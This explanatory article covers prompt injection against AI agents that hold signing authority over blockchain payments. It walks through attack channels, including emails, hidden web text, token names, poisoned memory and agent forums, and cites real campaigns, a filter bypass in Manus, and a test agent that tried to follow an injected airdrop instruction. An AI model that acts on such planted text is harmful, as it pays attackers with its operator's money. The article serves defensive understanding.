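# Prompt injection and the signing authority of AI agents

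## What are prompt injection and signing authority?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a language model. An attacker writes text that, when the model reads it, makes the model act against the instructions of its user or of the operator, the company that runs the software. In a plain chatbot, the result is often no worse than a wrong or embarrassing answer. The risk is greater with an agent, which is a language model connected to tools that can affect things outside the conversation, for example by sending email, changing files or moving money.

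Signing authority is the set of transactions and messages for which an agent can obtain a valid signature. On a blockchain, a signature authorizes a transfer of money, so an agent that pays bills there can lose only what its signing authority covers.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, treats the model as an untrusted component and places the security rules in the software around it. The argument for applying this approach to money is that no change to the model alone can rule out prompt injection, and that whether a successful attack results in theft depends mainly on what the agent can sign.

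Suppose a furniture maker owes its timber supplier $4,200. The bookkeeper sends the firm's agent a one-line request to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The agent can search the firm's mail and send payments. The mailbox contains the real invoice, but also a message from a stranger who has copied the supplier's letterhead and listed a different account for the payment.

### How an agent works

The word "agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an agent in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The model at its centre only takes in text (sometimes images) and produces text. Its context window is everything it takes in at one time. For the furniture maker's agent, that window holds the operator's standing instructions, the bookkeeper's request,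 descriptions of the tools and whatever the tools have fetched so far. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes all of this as glued together into one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes.

A model cannot pay a bill. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer of the Claude models explains that the model "never runs anything on its own". It produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the details, and ordinary software carries the request out. OpenAI's *Function calling* sets out the same cycle for its own models. In the invoice case it runs like this:

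1. The software sends the model the operator's instructions, the bookkeeper's request and the list of tools.
2. The model returns a call to the mail tool, with the supplier's name as the search term.
3. The software runs the search and adds the messages it finds, including the stranger's, to the context window.
4. The model returns a call to the payment tool, with an amount and an account number.
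5. The software makes the payment and passes the result back to the model, which writes the bookkeeper a closing message.

Software can check the request after the model produces the payment call and before the payment is made. UC San Diego's *Tool calling*, a guide for the university's developers, tells them to check every argument and the user's permission before running anything, because "the model does not authorize an action". But nothing in the cycle forces a developer to do this, and without a check, every call the model produces takes effect.

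Developers have less opportunity to check what comes in. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model provider's own servers. When they do, Anthropic explains, the results usually go back to the model before the developer's software receives any response, so that software can't inspect a fetched page before the model reads it.

### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

In September 2022, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, after an old attack on databases called SQL injection. Riley Goodside had already posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was instructed to translate a text into French. The text was itself an order to ignore that instruction and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, even when the prompt included a long warning that the text might contain such tricks.

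A website is vulnerable to SQL injection when it builds database commands by pasting a visitor's input into a half-finished command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database run it. Developers were building GPT-3 prompts the same way, joining their own instructions to a stranger's text. Websites can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. This fix isn't available for a language model, because it receives the instructions and the text as a single stream of tokens.

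On 15 September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. Willison recorded that users got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten the president. Attacks like these are direct prompt injections, in which the person typing into the system attacks its operator.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, published in February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the user is innocent and an attacker places instructions in content that the model will fetch during its work. One of their targets was Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4 and could read the web page open in the user's browser. They found that instructions on the page steered the model even when the text was invisible to the user. They compared processing fetched text to running a stranger's program. The attacker needs no account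 on the victim's system and almost no knowledge of the model. Greshake and colleagues also foresaw automated attacks on assistants that read email, with financial gain as one possible aim.

The stranger's message to the furniture maker is an indirect prompt injection, though it may not look like one. It might contain an order to the model, or just a statement, written as if from the supplier, that the account has changed, a trick that also works on human clerks. Either way, the attacker's text makes the model pay someone the bookkeeper did not mean to pay.

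Jailbreaking is a different attack from prompt injection, though many people use the names interchangeably. Someone who jailbreaks a model tries to get past the safety rules that its developer built into it, typically by describing a hypothetical scenario in which the chatbot has no restrictions. Willison (2024) objected to the confusion in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, proposing that an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined trusted text to untrusted text. Usage remains divided, and according to the security vendor Pillar Security, in *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, OWASP and MITRE, which publish widely used catalogues of attacks, both class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection.

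The difference matters for payments. Safety training may teach a model to refuse a request for a napalm recipe, but paying a 4,200-dollar invoice is the kind of work the operator wants done, and only the recipient is wrong. Willison also observed that developers who equate the two attacks often ignore prompt injection because they see a misbehaving chatbot as an embarrassment for its vendor rather than their own problem.

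### Keys, signatures and token approvals

Suppose the furniture maker pays its suppliers on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger of accounts and balances that many computers maintain together without a bank in charge. The project's guide *Ethereum accounts* explains that an ordinary account starts from a private key, a random secret of 64 hexadecimal characters. Software uses the private key to compute a public key, and the public key to compute an address, which serves as the account number. Nobody can derive the private key from the public key.

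A digital signature is a value that software computes from the private key and one particular message. Anyone can verify that the signature belongs to that account and that message without learning the private key. The stranger can't just announce to the network that the furniture maker is sending over 4,200 dollars, because the announcement would lack a valid signature and the network's computers would reject it. Snake Charmers' *A Developer's Guide to Ethereum, Pt. 2* explains that the only way to change anything on the ledger is a transaction that an account has signed. The stranger therefore needs help from someone or something that can get the furniture maker's signature.

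A wallet is the application through which people use an account. The balances are on the ledger, not in the wallet, and the private key gives the owner control over them.

A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. It has its own address and can own money, but it has no private key, so its code alone determines where the money goes. Smart contracts also record token balances, including those of dollar-pegged tokens that a firm might use to pay an invoice.

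Ethereum's ERC-20 standard gives token owners two ways to transfer tokens. The "transfer" function sends an amount immediately. The "approve" function grants a token approval, which lets another address withdraw tokens later, in one or more withdrawals, up to a set total. Honest services use approvals to collect what customers owe them, but a thief who is granted one can use it to steal tokens.

Ethereum's *ERC-2612* adds a function that lets the owner grant an approval by signing a message, without sending a transaction, so signing a message can cost the owner as much as signing a payment. Users often need an approval only once and commonly leave it in place afterwards, according to Ethereum's *Temporary Approval Extension for ERC-20*.

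In the invoice case, the stranger might do better to ask for an approval of 50,000 dollars than for a payment of 4,200. The bookkeeper would see an unchanged balance that day, and the stranger could take the money later, after the furniture maker's customers had paid.

### Holding a key and being able to use it

An agent can spend money without holding a private key. In the crudest design, the developer stores the key where the model can read it, perhaps in a file on the same machine. An injected instruction can then make the agent send the key to the attacker, who can use it without the agent. A more careful developer puts the key in a separate signing service. The agent's payment tool submits a proposed transaction, the service signs or rejects it, and the key never enters the context window.

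The separate service protects the key, but not necessarily the money. Algithami (2026) notes in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, a survey of 317 works, that possessing a private key "or signing capability" directly gives control over assets. If the service signs whatever the agent submits, the stranger's email works as well as before, and the agent becomes what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The attacker does lose lasting access, because without a copy of the key they can obtain no new signatures once someone shuts the agent off. Approvals that the service has already signed stay in force.

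This is why signing authority includes every signature the agent can obtain, wherever the key is. Newer kinds of account also separate authority from the key. Under ERC-4337, another Ethereum standard, a program can control which requests an account accepts, so according to Algithami, authorizing a transaction no longer depends on owning the key.

### Why a blockchain payment rarely comes back

Suppose the bookkeeper notices the wrong account number an hour later. If the agent paid by card, the firm can dispute the charge through the card company's process for returning the money. In *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns that cryptocurrency payments typically have no such protection. The payer usually gets the money back only if the recipient returns it.

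Nakamoto designed Bitcoin, the first large blockchain, to make payments hard to reverse. Nakamoto argued in *Bitcoin* that banks cannot offer truly final payments because they cannot avoid mediating disputes, and that the possibility of reversal makes commerce more expensive. Bitcoin's computers collect transactions into blocks. Each block takes a great deal of computation to produce and contains a fingerprint of the block before it. To undo a payment, someone has to redo the computation for its block and every later one, faster than the rest of the network extends the chain.

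Nakamoto calculated the chance of ever catching up from z blocks behind as (q/p)^z, where p is the probability that the rest of the network finds the next block and q is the smaller probability that the person trying to rewrite the chain finds it. At one block every ten minutes, an hour's delay puts the bookkeeper six blocks behind. Even with a tenth of the network's computing power, more than any furniture maker has, the bookkeeper's chance would be (1/9)^6, or about one in 530,000.

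Ethereum has since changed how its network agrees on blocks, so this calculation no longer applies to it, but the practical result still holds. Algithami describes finalized transactions on public blockchains as ones that nobody can roll back without violating the assumptions that the network's agreement depends on.

### The four conditions for theft

For the stranger to end up with the furniture maker's money, four things have to happen:

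1. The text reaches the agent. The mail search has to return the stranger's message, which it would not do if it covered only known senders.
2. The model acts on the text. It has to put the stranger's account number into the payment call and pass over the one on the real invoice.
3. The signer accepts the request. The signer may be a signing service, a person who clicks to confirm, or the agent's own software if that holds the key.
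4. The money does not come back. A successful card dispute would undo the theft, while a confirmed blockchain transfer leaves the firm hoping that the thief returns the money.

The probability of theft is the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it, so a defender can prevent theft by reducing any one of them to zero. Some are easier to reduce to zero than others. The Frontier Model Forum describes model failures as probabilistic and hard to predict, whereas permissions and the environment in which tools run are well suited to fixed rules. The Forum adds in its brief that the same injection may do little harm in an agent with narrow permissions and a great deal in one with broad access to files and stored credentials.

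Training a model to resist attacks makes it less likely to act on the stranger's text. A signing rule can make a particular payment impossible, whatever the model requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a prohibited action as a security violation if the software blocks it before execution. The protection therefore depends on which payments the rule prohibits. If the furniture maker's signing service pays only accounts on a list of known suppliers, the stranger gets nothing, but if its only rule is a limit of 5,000 dollars per payment, the stranger's payment of 4,200 dollars goes through.

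## Where can an attacker place instructions that the agent will read?

The stranger who wants the furniture maker's money sent the firm's agent an email. Outsiders can also write to the web pages where the agent looks up suppliers, the list of tokens in the firm's wallet, the smart contracts the agent checks before paying into them, and the agent's own notes on earlier payments.

The table lists nine channels that carry untrusted content, meaning anything someone other than the user or operator could have written. In the last column, "real attempts" means researchers found attacks aimed at other people's agents, whether or not anyone lost money. "Experiments" means researchers ran the attack themselves. "Proposed" means someone has described the attack without reporting a test. An NFT is a token that stands for a single item, such as a picture. A block explorer is a website that displays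 the ledger, and an event log is a record that a contract writes to the ledger when it runs.

| Channel | Who can write to it, and the cost | How the text reaches the model | Why the agent reads it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails and invoices | Anyone who knows the address; free | The mail tool returns the message | Bills arrive there | Experiments |
| Web pages and search results | Anyone; a domain name and some work on search ranking | A browsing tool returns the page, including hidden text | To find prices, instructions and suppliers | Real attempts, experiments |
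| Comments in contract source code | Whoever deploys the contract; a network fee | A block explorer returns the published code | To learn what a contract does before using it | Experiments on models that audit code |
| Token names, symbols and NFT metadata | Anyone; network fees | The wallet tool lists holdings by name | To know what the wallet holds | Proposed, with one related experiment |
| Transaction memos and event logs | Anyone; a network fee | The history tool returns the records | To match payments to invoices | Proposed |
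| Social and governance posts | Anyone with an account; often free | A social media or forum tool returns the post | To answer replies, follow markets or vote | Real attempts, one large theft, experiments |
| Tool descriptions and outputs | The tool's publisher, or whoever supplies its data; often free | Descriptions load with the tool list, outputs after each call | To choose a tool and use its results | Experiments |
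| Stored memory | Anyone whose messages the agent saves; one message | Software adds saved text to later prompts | To remember earlier work | Experiments |
| Messages from other agents | Anyone who runs an agent or joins the chat; free or nearly so | The message arrives in a chat or feed | To negotiate and share work | Real attempts, experiments |

### Email and group chat

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested several of these channels on OpenClaw, a personal agent running on a real server. The agent had live test accounts for email and chat, and a wallet holding a small balance on Solana, another blockchain. Many of the injected texts looked like ordinary office paperwork. In one, the attacker's goal was hidden as the last item of a handover checklist. Another included a forged trail of approvals to make the action seem already agreed.

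Group chats were the weakest point. An outsider in a shared WhatsApp, Telegram or Slack group only had to mention the agent and make a request, such as a transfer of cryptocurrency. In May 2026 this worked every time with all five models tested: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. The software around the model may be partly responsible. Zhao and colleagues point out that some systems label outside messages the same way as instructions, so the model has little basis for telling them apart.

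An email can lead an agent to make a payment even when the agent's task has nothing to do with money. Researchers at Yale and Cornell Tech gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5, access to an inbox and a wallet, and told them only to summarize the mail. One email came from an impostor claiming to be the wallet's owner. Five of the ten models paid the impostor at least once in 20 attempts, according to the news site Coin-Turk's late 2026 article *Yale ve Cornell, AI ajanların cüzdan limitlerini izinsiz artırdığını buldu*.

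### Web pages that ask agents for money

In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described two groups of live websites that carried hidden instructions for agents. The first site described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* posed as documentation for a Python library called requests-secure-v2. The attacker had filled the page with keywords so that it would rank high when a programmer or a programmer's agent searched for help with an installation error.

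The page blamed the error on a missing license. In text placed off-screen, where human visitors would not see it, the attacker told agents to buy a developer key for $3.00 through a card payment link. The page also had code to send about 0.0012 ether, Ethereum's own currency, to a fixed address and then display a fake key. The attacker repeated the claim in JSON-LD, a format websites use to describe themselves to search engines. According to Zscaler, some agents may give this structured data more weight than ordinary page text. The page also showed human visitors a request for payment.

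Nobody has shown that any agent has paid the attacker outside a laboratory. The attacker's Ethereum address had received money, but in larger amounts than the page requested, so Zscaler suspects that the attacker had used the address in earlier attacks. Card payments would not appear in that address's transactions.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have kept each request to between one and five dollars to avoid fraud alerts and stay within an agent's spending limit. The attacker also had ten code repositories on GitHub that linked to similar pages, and small payments from many agents could add up.

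Zscaler tested which of 26 models would pay when run in an agent with a browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, in a sandbox without real money. Four paid: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. This result covers a single attacker's page and does not give a success rate per attempt. An attacker who tailored the text to a particular model might do better.

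The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for models to rank it as the official one. When Zscaler's agent also had the real site's content, none of the 26 models accepted the fake site. Without the real site's content, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. The agent had no payment tool in this test, but a user who trusted its answer could have ended up on the attacker's site.

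Other researchers have found hidden instructions on live websites. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identifies 22 techniques for embedding them, according to a summary in OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*. Forcepoint's X-Labs verified ten live examples, some aimed at financial fraud, according to OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*.

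### Comments in contract source code

An attacker can put a false safety claim, or an order to the model, in the comments of a smart contract's source code. A blockchain stores the contract as bytecode, a compiled form that is hard for people to read, so developers publish the source code on a block explorer, which checks that it matches the bytecode. An agent about to pay into an unfamiliar contract has good reason to read this code. But the compiler discards comments, which are notes for human readers, so code can pass the explorer's check even if its comments are false or malicious.

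Experiments so far suggest that comments alone have little effect. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether altered comments could stop attackers' models from finding flaws in published contracts. Across 341 contracts in August 2026, the comments reduced the share of flaws that GLM 5.2 fully identified from 32 to 29 percent, and GPT 5.5's share from 28 to 25 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8's share rose from 14 to 18 percent. Each model saw each contract once, so the comments were not tuned to its answers, unlike those in the adaptive attack on AI vulnerability detectors in *ALIBI* (2026).

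A model can check a comment against the code beside it. This is much harder when the developer has published only bytecode, which may still contain readable text. *The Deception Delta* (Schefold, 2026) tested 22 models from early 2026 on the bytecode of contracts with a hidden function for draining deposits. The models found the function in 50 percent of runs when the contract had honest, descriptive labels, and in 32 percent when the labels were removed. They found it in 30 percent when a planted message falsely claimed that the Ethereum Foundation had verified the contract as safe, which is only slightly less often than with the labels removed.

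A fake audit report that presented the drain as a normal accounting step was more troublesome. Some models described the mechanism correctly but declared it harmless. In a smaller test with eight models, access to the source code raised detection of the drains from 42 to 98 percent. These experiments measure the risk that an agent will approve a contract it should have rejected. None of them made an agent pay anyone.

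### A token whose name is a sentence

Cobo's *AI-specific risks*, part of a wallet maker's manual, describes an attack through the name of a token. Applied to the furniture maker, it would work like this:

1. The attacker writes a token contract. Under the ERC-20 standard, a token can have a name, which is a piece of text that the contract returns on request. The attacker makes it a sentence telling the reader to send the wallet's dollars to a certain address.
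2. The attacker deploys the contract and pays the network's fee.
3. The attacker sends some of the tokens to the furniture maker's address, which is visible on the ledger to anyone who looks up the firm's past payments.
4. The bookkeeper asks the agent whether the firm has enough money for an invoice. The agent calls its wallet tool, which finds every token at the address and asks each contract for the name.
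5. The tool returns a list of balances. The dollar tokens are on it, and so is the attacker's sentence, in the place where a name belongs.
6. The list enters the context window. If the model treats the sentence as an instruction, it produces a payment call.

The attack can work even if the firm never buys, sells or clicks on the token, whereas the victim of an ordinary token scam usually does one of these. Some agents receive token balances without asking for them. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes trading agents whose software inserted token balances, market data and recent memory into every prompt.

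Cobo gives the attack as an example and does not report seeing it. The nearest experiment is in *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), which tested wallet agents in October 2026 with traps that included an airdrop, an unrequested gift of tokens. Claude Opus 5.5 declined it. The agent running on Claude Haiku reported that it had tried to follow the attacker's instructions, but a safety filter in the surrounding software blocked the call. Each agent faced the trap only once, and both knew the blockchain was a test system.

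The attack is possible because an ordinary blockchain transfer needs only the sender's signature, not the recipient's permission. With a token, the attacker also writes the contract that records who owns it, and that contract can list the furniture maker as an owner without any action by the firm. The firm cannot remove the entry from the ledger. It can only use wallet software that hides unfamiliar tokens, which keeps the sentence out of the agent's context window if the agent's tool uses the same filter.

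Unrequested tokens can carry text, and they may also expand an agent's permissions. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records a theft in May 2026 from a wallet linked to the chatbot Grok. According to AMBCrypto, the attacker first sent the wallet an NFT that unlocked the agent's permission to make transfers.

Payments can also carry messages. An Ethereum transaction has a field for input data, and *Talking Transactions* (2025) studies how people already use it to write to one another. An attacker could send the furniture maker a cent with a note attached, and the agent would read the note while matching incoming payments to invoices. In an event log example from Cobo's manual, the entry reports a successful transaction and adds that the owner has approved a new contract, which belongs to the attacker. The entry makes a false statement about the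 wallet's settings without giving the agent an order.

### Social posts and other agents

An agent that answers people on social media has to read what they write. Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, tested this with ElizaOS, a framework for building agents that trade cryptocurrency and post online. They connected an ElizaOS bot to an X account and an Ethereum wallet, then replied to one of its posts with a polite request to transfer 0.001 ether to "my other account". The bot sent the ether, first on a test network and then on the main Ethereum network with real money.

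Attackers can also place instructions in governance posts. Some cryptocurrency projects manage shared funds through a DAO, an organization whose members vote on proposals, and an agent must read the proposals to vote sensibly. Patlan and colleagues included simulated votes in their benchmark, with injected text claiming that the user had already approved a particular choice.

Real attempts appeared in early 2026 on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, many of which ran on OpenClaw. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* follows one account that posted a story about its abusive owner and said it would share the owner's private key in revenge. Agents drawn in by the story could find the account's other posts, which contained instructions to create a cryptocurrency transfer tool with the confirmation step turned off. Some agents recognized the attack and warned others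 in the comments.

Other users put payment instructions in different parts of the site. Blaze Media's *Scammers are now using AI chatbots for financial extortion* (2026) reports some in the description of a community, and AI-Radar reports instructions to pay 0.1 ether at the bottom of a programming guide. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) counted 9,247 posts containing prompt injections.

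Most of the observed injections came from a single malicious actor, according to research cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. People rather than agents may have written them, since anyone could post through the site's programming interface, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains. There is also little evidence that money was stolen. Zenity Labs did not verify that any of the attacks worked, and *Form Without Function* (2026) found little sign in a preliminary sample that posts had led to blockchain transactions. In several cases the transaction was older than the post that mentioned it.

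A post on Moltbook can reach agents around the world. The Decoder reported that agents on the site reread posts every 30 minutes, and that Zenity's researchers ran a controlled campaign that got more than 1,000 agent endpoints in over 70 countries to visit a website within a week. The researchers went no further than this harmless request. The Decoder also reported that in their laboratory tests, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus mostly ignored crude injections, but posts written as stories about agents' own concerns were highly effective.

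### Tools and what they return

A tool's description is in the agent's context window from the start of every task, so a developer who installs someone else's payment tool lets that person put text in the model's context each time. Algithami warns that a hostile description could manipulate the agent. Even a legitimate tool can return hostile text when its data comes from outside, as the wallet tool does in the token example. An attacker can also write fake tool output into an email or document, a technique Zhao and colleagues used.

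Software packages can also carry code that acts without a second successful injection. In *LivePI*, the agent fetched an attacker's package from a public repository during a programming task, and the package's code did the harm when the agent ran it. These attacks often succeeded, but the benchmark had only four such cases, too few to estimate a reliable success rate.

### False memories

Many agents save notes or conversations and reread them later. Patlan and colleagues showed in March 2025 how an attacker can use these saved records to redirect someone else's payment. ElizaOS stored conversations with all users on all platforms in one database and added parts of them to later prompts.

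The attacker wrote to the bot on Discord, a chat service. The message contained a fake conversation history, written in the format ElizaOS used for its own records, that gave the attacker's address as the destination for transfers. It ended with a harmless question about flowers. The bot answered it and saved the whole message. Later, on X, another user asked the bot to send ether to someone. The software retrieved the fake history along with the request, and the bot sent the ether to the attacker on a test network.

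Patlan and colleagues had already blocked their simple request on X by putting text from X between markers and telling the model to treat anything inside as data. This defense didn't stop the false memory, which entered through the database. If the bot's owner had recently made a legitimate transfer through another channel and the bot remembered it, none of the prompt-based defenses on X blocked a malicious request, apparently because the model took the earlier payment as a precedent.

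An attacker with access to the database could also write false memories directly into it. The researchers did this with an agent for Cosmos, another blockchain, and redirected a transfer on its test network. This method is harder because the attacker first has to break into the database.

The researchers built CrAIBench, a set of simulated cryptocurrency tasks, to measure the problem more widely. Its main part has 564 injections and 135 multi-step tasks covering basic blockchain operations, trading, and DAOs and NFTs. They placed the same core attack text either in data that a tool returned or in the agent's memory, and compared results for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Injection through tool data almost never worked against Claude Sonnet 3.7, but injection through memory still succeeded in 55.1 percent of cases against the most advanced reasoning model in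 the test. Telling the models to ask for confirmation before any payment helped much more against poisoned data than against poisoned memory.

CrAIBench inserted the false memories directly, so its figures don't reflect how hard it is for an attacker to get a message saved in the agent's memory. The Discord experiment suggests that a single message can be enough.

Training worked better than warnings. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on examples that included poisoned memories. In 121 attacks on simpler, single-step tasks, the success rate fell from 85.1 to 1.7 percent. They did not report adaptive attacks on the trained model, so the result is little evidence of how it would hold up against an attacker who knows about the training and tries to get around it.

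All these models are now old, so the percentages are no guide to current ones, but the weakness persists. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents in commerce, lists two later papers on memory poisoning: *MemoryGraft*, from December 2025, which plants false records of past experience, and another from January 2026. Zhao and colleagues cite work on OpenClaw in which background tasks silently polluted the agent's memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that separate research teams published four attacks on agents within ten days in July 2026, including one that used poisoned memory.

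### Why filtering one channel is not enough

Suppose each of the nine channels independently gives an attacker a 5 percent chance of success. An attacker who tries all nine succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95^9, or about 37 percent. If the furniture maker filters its email perfectly, the attacker still has eight channels and a chance of 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34 percent. These numbers are invented, but in general an attacker who can choose between channels loses little when one closes.

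Text also moves between channels. In the ElizaOS attack, the hostile text arrived on Discord and reached the model through memory. A filter on X would not have caught it, because the message on X was an honest user's request. Text from a web page that the agent summarizes in its notes, or from an email that it forwards to another agent, can take a similar route, and may then look like the agent's own work.

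Checking everything that enters the context window would close these gaps only if the filter could recognize hostile text, which attackers can disguise. Salt Labs, a security research group, sent emails with hidden instructions to Manus, a commercial agent that warned its owner when it detected such text. According to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, the researchers got past this protection by writing their instructions in an obscure form of JavaScript, which Manus decoded and ran before warning its owner. The company behind Manus has since fixed the flaw.

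An attacker does not need to disguise a false statement, such as a notice of a new account number, because an honest supplier that had changed banks would write the same thing.

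## Can a model be made to separate instructions from data?

Programmers have a reliable fix for SQL injection. Nobody has one for prompt injection, and it isn't obvious that anyone will.

### The fix for SQL injection

Suppose the furniture maker has a web page where a visitor types a supplier's name and gets that supplier's phone number. A careless programmer builds the database command by joining pieces of text:

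```
query = "SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = '" + typed + "'"
database.run(query)
```

The single quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. If a visitor types a quotation mark within the name, the database ends the name there and treats whatever follows as part of the command. With a few more words, the visitor can get every supplier's number or, on some systems, delete the whole table.

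The safe version is called a parameterized query:

```
query = "SELECT phone FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?"
database.run(query, [typed])
```

Here the database works out the structure of the command without the visitor's text. The command is one search with one comparison, and the question mark holds a place for one value. The visitor's text can only fill that place. A quotation mark in it is an ordinary character to compare with the stored names, so the database looks for a supplier whose name is the whole text and finds none. This works for any text, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

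*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the fix for SQL injection depends on SQL having a grammar. A parser can use that grammar to tell a command from a value. English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

A parameterized query stops the database from running a stranger's text as code, but it doesn't check whether the text is true, so the database will still store a false phone number.

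### The confused deputy

A language model predicts each next token from the whole sequence in its context window. That sequence has no equivalent of the question mark in a parameterized SQL query, which would reserve a place for a stranger's email and keep it from being read as instructions.

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He warned developers not to expect an equivalent of the parameterized query for prompt injection, and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully prevent such attacks. He recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

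The confused deputy comes from a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler, a program that translates code, with permission to write usage statistics to the directory where the company also kept its billing records. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and when one user named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system had no way to determine on whose behalf the compiler was writing.

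Hardy's remedy was to make users hand over a permission along with the file name. The compiler would then write the user's output with the user's own permission, so an attempt to write to the billing file would fail. This limits what a program can be tricked into doing, although the program remains just as easy to trick.

David C argues that a classical confused deputy can be fixed in this way but a language model remains confusable, so developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. One rule in the article, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. This is close to Hardy's remedy. An agent reading the stranger's email would then have no right to spend the furniture maker's money, because the stranger has no such right. David C suggests that a system that can't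 tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

People who say that the model alone can't fix prompt injection may mean that no part of the model enforces a boundary between instructions and data, that legitimate documents also contain instructions, or that an attacker will find even rare errors. These arguments support different conclusions.

### No part of the model enforces a boundary

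Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the architectural argument as a theorem. They require a model's decisions about tools and refusals to depend only on what an outsider's text means, and not on how the outsider encoded it. An email in plain English and the same email in an obscure code should lead to the same decision. They argue that training can't guarantee this, in three steps:

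1. Trusted and untrusted text pass through the same embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The word "pay" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the source from the numbers is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions to 1 when the distributions don't overlap. With a TV of 0.9, even the best guesser is wrong 5 percent of the time.
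2. Untrusted text affects the model's decisions through attention, the mechanism by which the model combines information from different tokens. A model without this route couldn't use the email at all.
3. An attacker can encode the same message in endless ways, and training covers only finitely many. Correct behavior on those doesn't guarantee correct behavior on the rest.

The third step shows that training can't provide a guarantee, but not that every trained model has a flaw. For example, a model that never called the payment tool would meet the requirement perfectly, whatever its architecture. In the first step, the overlap is certain for the raw embeddings, but Pant and colleagues have to assume it for the model's later layers. They support the assumption with measurements on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in which system prompts and user messages became more distinct in the early layers and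 less distinct toward the output. Those measurements don't give the total variation distance that the formula needs.

They do suggest that a model learns something about the difference between instructions and data, so it is too strong to say that current models make "no distinction". But nothing forces the models to act on that difference.

A bigger problem is that satisfying the theorem's requirement does not prevent a model from paying the invoice. A model that paid the stranger every time, however the email was encoded, would also satisfy it.

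In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) prove a different limit, which applies to wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They have checked the proof by computer. A wrapper can't leave every safe prompt unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and make every result safe, all at once. For example, if prompts lie along a line and their danger score rises smoothly from 0 to 1, with only scores below 0.5 counted as safe, the wrapper must leave the prompts at 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Because similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at 0.5 unchanged, and that prompt isn't safe.

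This matters less for payments than the paper's title suggests. A filter that blocks some prompts outright can reject one prompt and pass a nearly identical one, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, changes to the model's architecture and checks on its output.

The theorem by Pant and colleagues doesn't cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose attention blocks untrusted text from certain computations, or systems in which outside software authorizes each action. So the architectural argument shows that today's standard models have no guarantee, but leaves open whether a model with a different design could have one.

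Researchers have already built models that don't consume a single undifferentiated stream of tokens. This contradicts the premise of an essay published by O'Reilly, which says that prompt injection "isn't a bug a future model will lack" because models consume such a stream.

### Models that mark untrusted text

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks data with a rotation. The software splits the numbers that represent each data token into pairs and rotates every pair by 90 degrees. The model therefore receives different numbers for the word "pay" in an email than in the operator's instructions, and an attacker can't undo the rotation by typing anything. The software must be told which text is data, and the tests cover only single exchanges, not the many steps of an agent's work.

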